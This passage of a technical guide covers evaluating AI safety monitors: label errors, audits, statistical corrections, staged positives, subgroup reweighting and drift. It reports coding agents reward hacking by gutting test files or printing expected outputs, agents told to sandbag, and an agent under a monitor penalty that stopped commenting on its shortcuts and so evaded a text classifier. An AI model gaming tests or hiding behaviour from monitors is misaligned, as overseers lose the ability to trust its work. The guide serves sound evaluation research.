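because a good monitor flags the positives hidden among the labelled negatives. With b = 0.02, a perfect monitor that catches every positive appears to have an FPR of 2%. To bring this down to 1%, the evaluator would have to raise the threshold until the monitor caught only half the positives. If two ROC curves cross at low FPRs, this shift can put the wrong monitor first. METR expects a 6% error rate in the part of MALT that nobody reviewed, and left those runs out of its monitor tests.

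### Errors that favour one monitor

Label errors can reverse a comparison when they are related to the monitors' scores. Suppose a test set contains 100 true positives, of which monitor A catches 88 and monitor B catches 85. The labeller wrongly marks ten of the 100 as harmless. B missed all ten, while A caught eight of them:

| | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 true positives | 88 | 85 |
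| The ten that the labeller dropped | 8 | 0 |
| The 90 labelled positives | 80 | 85 |

A now appears to catch 89% of positives and B 94%. The eight dropped cases that A caught also count as false alarms. If A and B missed none of the same labelled positives, A alone caught five of the 90 and B alone caught ten. McNemar's exact test then gives p = 0.30. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, the test would give p < 0.001 in favour of B, the worse monitor.

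This pattern is likely when the labeller and monitor B are related language models that overlook the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models as judges of other models' answers and compared their grades with the correct answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. Some judges also considerably overrated models from their own provider. Apollo Research reduced this risk by telling its labelling models about each inserted failure, but could not rule out shared blind spots.

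A monitor can also learn the labeller's mistakes from its training data. In *hacktrace*, a language model at first reviewed only the coding attempts that had passed the visible tests or changed them, apart from some very short ones. All other attempts counted as honest. On problems where the agent could not edit the tests, a later review of the failed attempts in the test set found that 7.4% of them were unsuccessful shortcuts. The researchers then scored the same trained probes against the completed labels:

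| Probe | AUROC, first labels | AUROC, completed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed averages of the activations | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Learned weighting of the tokens | 0.975 | 0.996 |

The first probe had partly learned to recognise whether a solution passed the tests, and the first set of labels rewarded it for this.

Labellers also tend to make more mistakes on hard cases. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that the best possible ranking of the cases stays the best under a broad class of such errors. However, these errors can still reverse the order of two imperfect monitors.

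A label can also be accurate by its own definition and still measure the wrong thing. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, on 44 benchmarks of alignment failures. One benchmark was meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but its labels recorded whether the answer was correct. Showing Jev the true answer raised its AUROC on that label from 0.540 to 0.941. The same change lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288 on a label for whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion. A developer comparing Jev with and without the true answer would therefore get opposite results from the two labels.

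### Auditing the labels

When both thresholds are fixed, cases that only one monitor flags have the highest priority for label review, as they do for label collection. In the example, reviewing all of these cases would restore the eight dropped positives that A caught. A would then have caught 88 of the 98 labeled positives and B 85, which ranks them correctly. The two dropped positives that both monitors missed would stay mislabeled, but this wouldn't affect either monitor's count of catches.

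Reviewers should not know which monitor raised the flag or see the existing label. They also have to review the cases labelled negative on which the monitors disagreed, since the eight missing positives were among them.

Correcting labels only where one monitor disagrees with them would bias a later comparison in that monitor's favour. Guo and colleagues found faulty labels in three benchmarks by looking at Jev's confident disagreements. On a separate set of responses to harmful requests, human labels matched Jev's in 49% of the 116 cases where Jev disagreed with the benchmark's automatic scorer. Checking such disagreements is an efficient way to find bad labels, but each correction turns one of Jev's errors into a success, and wrong labels that Jev agreed with remain.

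The audit therefore also needs a random sample of the other cases. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applied a similar design to 150 agent runs that two language models had labelled independently. Two groups of people reviewed all 74 runs where the models disagreed and a stratified random sample of 30 where they agreed. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given them. The sample of 30 is the only check on mistakes that both models made.

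A random sample can reveal an error that nobody thought to look for. In *hacktrace*, the language model that made the labels later judged a random sample of 1,000 attempts it had skipped, all from problems where the agent could edit the tests. It found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of them, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file without writing any solution, and a minimum-length rule had kept these attempts out of the first review. The model then judged every attempt of this kind. Only five (0.55%) of the other 901 sampled attempts were shortcuts.

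A human annotator later checked 305 of the labelled attempts without seeing the labels and agreed with 97% of them. The sample included a set number from each category, so the 3% disagreement is not an error rate for the whole data set. All 30 unreviewed negatives in the sample were correct, but 30 cases without an error show only that the error rate among unreviewed negatives is below about 10%.

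Auditing every case is feasible for a small test set. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent transcripts, two people reviewed each transcript and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five safe/unsafe labels but corrected the type of risk or harm 165 times, across 129 transcripts. Labels good enough for an overall AUROC may therefore be too unreliable for a comparison by risk type.

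### Corrections and bounds

If the test set is too large for people to label every case, they can label a random sample and use it to correct for errors in the other labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate how often a language model judge is right about correct answers and how often it is right about incorrect ones, then adjusts the measured accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this is riskier when comparing two models, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. When comparing monitors A and B, the evaluator should check the labels separately for cases that only A flags and cases that only B flags. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows the judge's error rates to vary between groups of cases.

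*Prediction-powered inference* avoids assumptions about the error rates. To compare two monitors' accuracy, the evaluator:

1. gives each case 1 if only A is right according to the model-made label, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, and averages these values over all cases;
2. recalculates the values with human labels on a random sample, and averages the changes;
3. adds the average change to the first average.

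The result is unbiased even if the model-made labels favour one monitor. The benefit of the extra cases depends on the correlation ρ between the values under human labels and those under model-made labels. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that the method can make a human-labelled sample worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size. This limit is about 5.3 times for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.3 times for 0.5.

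Without a human-labelled sample, the evaluator can still work out how many wrong labels would change the conclusion. In the example, B catches five more of the labelled positives than A does, so five wrong labels among the disagreements would remove that lead if correcting each one helped A. If the labeller could plausibly have made that many mistakes, the comparison is undecided, however small the p-value is.

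An evaluator can test how much label errors affect an AUROC gap by changing some labels and recalculating the gap. In *hacktrace*, one probe's AUROC was 0.006 lower than that of a rival detector that runs the language model again (95% interval for the deficit: 0.002 to 0.011). The researchers then changed a random 0.55% of the unreviewed negatives in the test set to positives, matching the error rate from their audit, and repeated this 100 times. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.012 below the rival's to 0.001 above it. The gap was significant with the labels held fixed, but label errors at a realistic rate could account for it. Random changes don't show the worst case, so the researchers also relabelled as positive the 42 unreviewed negatives that each detector scored highest. This raised that detector's AUROC by at most 0.003.

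### Staged and selected positives

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so most test sets contain positives that researchers staged or searched for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own.

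Staged positives can contain clues that real ones would lack. When METR told an agent to underperform, the agent's reasoning often mentioned the instruction. METR had a language model delete these mentions and edit all the other reasoning traces in the same way, so that signs of editing would not reveal which examples were positives. METR still describes the staged examples as often obvious, and regards a strong result on MALT as neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

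In *hacktrace*, the prompt for problems with read-only tests told the agent that it could print the expected outputs directly. About 93% of the resulting shortcuts on the test problems included a code comment naming the trick. This gives monitors that read text an advantage they could lose if an agent tried to hide its shortcuts.

Searching for natural examples introduces a different bias. METR found its unprompted cases of reward hacking partly by looking for unusual scores and keywords such as "cheating" and "hack". Cases with ordinary scores and none of these words are less likely to be in the data, so a monitor's ability to catch them has little effect on its measured performance.

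Prompts also change how common the behaviour is. On problems with read-only tests, the share of shortcuts in *hacktrace* fell from 22% to 0.9% under a neutral prompt. That drop would reduce the precision of a monitor with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01 from 96% to 42%. When the agent could edit the tests, removing the phrase "by any means necessary" changed the share only slightly, from 16.3% to 19.5%.

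The neutral prompt for read-only tests produced 37 shortcuts. The detector that re-reads the finished files had a higher AUROC in the main test than an activation probe that takes less compute. At the thresholds from that test, however, the detector caught 26 of the 37 shortcuts and the probe caught 32. The shortcuts came from only ten problems, which is too few to establish that the ranking reversed.

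### Subgroups and reweighting

An overall result can hide the fact that each monitor is better at a different kind of case. *hacktrace* compared a probe on the agent's activations with a simple classifier that uses 22 features of the final code and test files. These are the average AUROCs within problems, with 95% intervals for the paired differences:

| | Editable tests (155 problems) | Read-only tests (84 problems) | All 239 problems |
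|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| File-feature classifier | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Difference | −0.010 (−0.017 to −0.003) | 0.024 (0.012 to 0.038) | 0.002 (−0.005 to 0.009) |

Overall the two look tied, but the classifier is significantly better when the agent can edit the tests and the probe is significantly better when it cannot. The overall difference depends on the mix of problems. If w is the share of problems with editable tests,

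difference = w × (−0.010) + (1 − w) × 0.024

In the test set, w is 0.65. The developer can replace it with the share expected in deployment:

| Share with editable tests | Probe minus classifier | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.014 | 0.005 to 0.023 |
| 65% (test set) | 0.002 | −0.005 to 0.009 |
| 90% | −0.007 | −0.013 to 0.000 |

The two monitors break even at about 71%. A developer who can tell the two kinds of problem apart could also use a different monitor for each.

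Reweighting corrects only the group proportions. It assumes that the cases within each group resemble those in deployment, and it can't help with a type of risk that is missing from the test set. It can also give a lot of weight to very few cases. If a group with five positives makes up half of expected traffic, those five will largely determine the result.

For a pooled AUROC, the evaluator also has to reweight comparisons between groups:

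pooled AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h p_g × q_h × θ_gh

Here p_g is the share of positives that belong to group g, q_h is the share of negatives that belong to group h, and θ_gh is the chance that a positive from g scores above a negative from h. Because the pooled AUROC also compares positives and negatives from different groups, a monitor can be better in every group and still have the lower pooled AUROC. Suppose there are two equally common types of task, and A has an AUROC of 0.90 within each, while B has 0.85 both within and between types. If A gives much higher scores to everything in the second type, its AUROC might be 0.50 for first-type positives against second-type negatives, and 0.995 for second-type positives against first-type negatives. A's pooled AUROC would then be 0.82, below B's 0.85. A is still the better choice if the developer can set a separate threshold for each type.

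Results on test sets that combine several risks should be reported separately for each risk. In METR's tests, access to the agent's reasoning was essential for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. Apollo Research found that a single judge's rank correlation with the reference varied by up to about 0.15 between types of failure. Unwanted deletions were the easiest to grade for nearly every judge, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most.

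### Behaviour that changes after the test

Test cases that represent an agent's behaviour today may not represent it next year, especially if the monitor influences the agent. *hacktrace* trained a coding agent with a penalty based on the scores of a classifier that uses the words in the agent's files. On the stored test set, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for an activation probe. During training, the classifier's AUROC on the agent's new passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The agent still took shortcuts but had largely stopped writing comments about them. The activation probe, which was not used in the penalty, flagged 96% of these shortcuts.

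Results on the stored test cases did not indicate that a gap of 0.03 would become so large. It was also possible to avoid the problem without reading activations. When the researchers used the file-feature classifier as the penalty instead, it still had an AUROC of 0.98 after the same amount of training.

Developers can look for such changes by regularly labelling a random sample of recent cases, including some that no monitor flagged, and repeating the paired comparison. They should also re-audit the labels each time. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* warns that a language model that labelled one version of an agent accurately may make different mistakes on the next.
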